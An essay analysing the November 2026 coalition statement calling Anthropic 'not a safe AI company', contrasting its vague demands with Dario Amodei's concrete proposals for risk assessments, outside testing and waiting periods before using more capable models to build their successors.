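On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against the company. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories included safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc, and Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI, both signed. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

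*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. It first accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, then of using safety as a brand while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It ends by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urging people to "reject its reckless attempt to amass power".

None of this is a requirement, because a company that wanted to comply couldn't tell what to change, by when, or who would check. "Reject" could mean not buying a company's shares, leaving a job there or voting for a stricter law. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and a specific demand would probably have split them. Verdon and Meindertsma, for example, would have been very unlikely to sign the same statement about a pause.

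Even the accusation about lobbying can support opposite demands. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of working to weaken safety bills, a charge that suggests the bills should have been stronger. An accelerationist could read "self-serving regulation" as rules that protect a large company from smaller rivals, and want fewer such rules.

The charge about pledges would be easier to turn into a checkable requirement. The organisers say that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A matching rule might require developers to give 60 days' public notice, with reasons, before weakening a published safety commitment. Many accelerationists could support that for the sake of honesty, and safety researchers would value the warning.

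Some signatories have gone further on their own. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make building it seem necessary.

Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the company's approach as a "middle way" between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly. The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), also called for slower progress in AI's capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published twelve days after the statement, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.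 He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but no one can hold the company to such a promise without a stated test.

His legislative proposals are much closer to requirements. Lifland (2026) quotes several in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the models, restoring a kind of check that California had dropped. Evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

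Critics of Anthropic have reason to look at what it asks legislators for in practice. A draft federal bill from the company leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the bill a company circulates shows what it is asking for. The worry is fair because later bargaining tends to start from the first draft.

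Anthropic has voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some proposals. It is experimenting with a 14-day waiting period, which is 16% to 23% of the length Amodei suggests for the law. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was mainly to improve security and alignment and did not follow any incident.

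Lifland, one of the joint essay's writers, supports the proposals on risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators, and likes the idea of a waiting period. His team estimates, using a model, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland would make the waiting period longer and prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China.

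Much also depends on who decides whether a new model is "significantly" more capable. A company that could decide this itself might release a series of small improvements and never have to wait.
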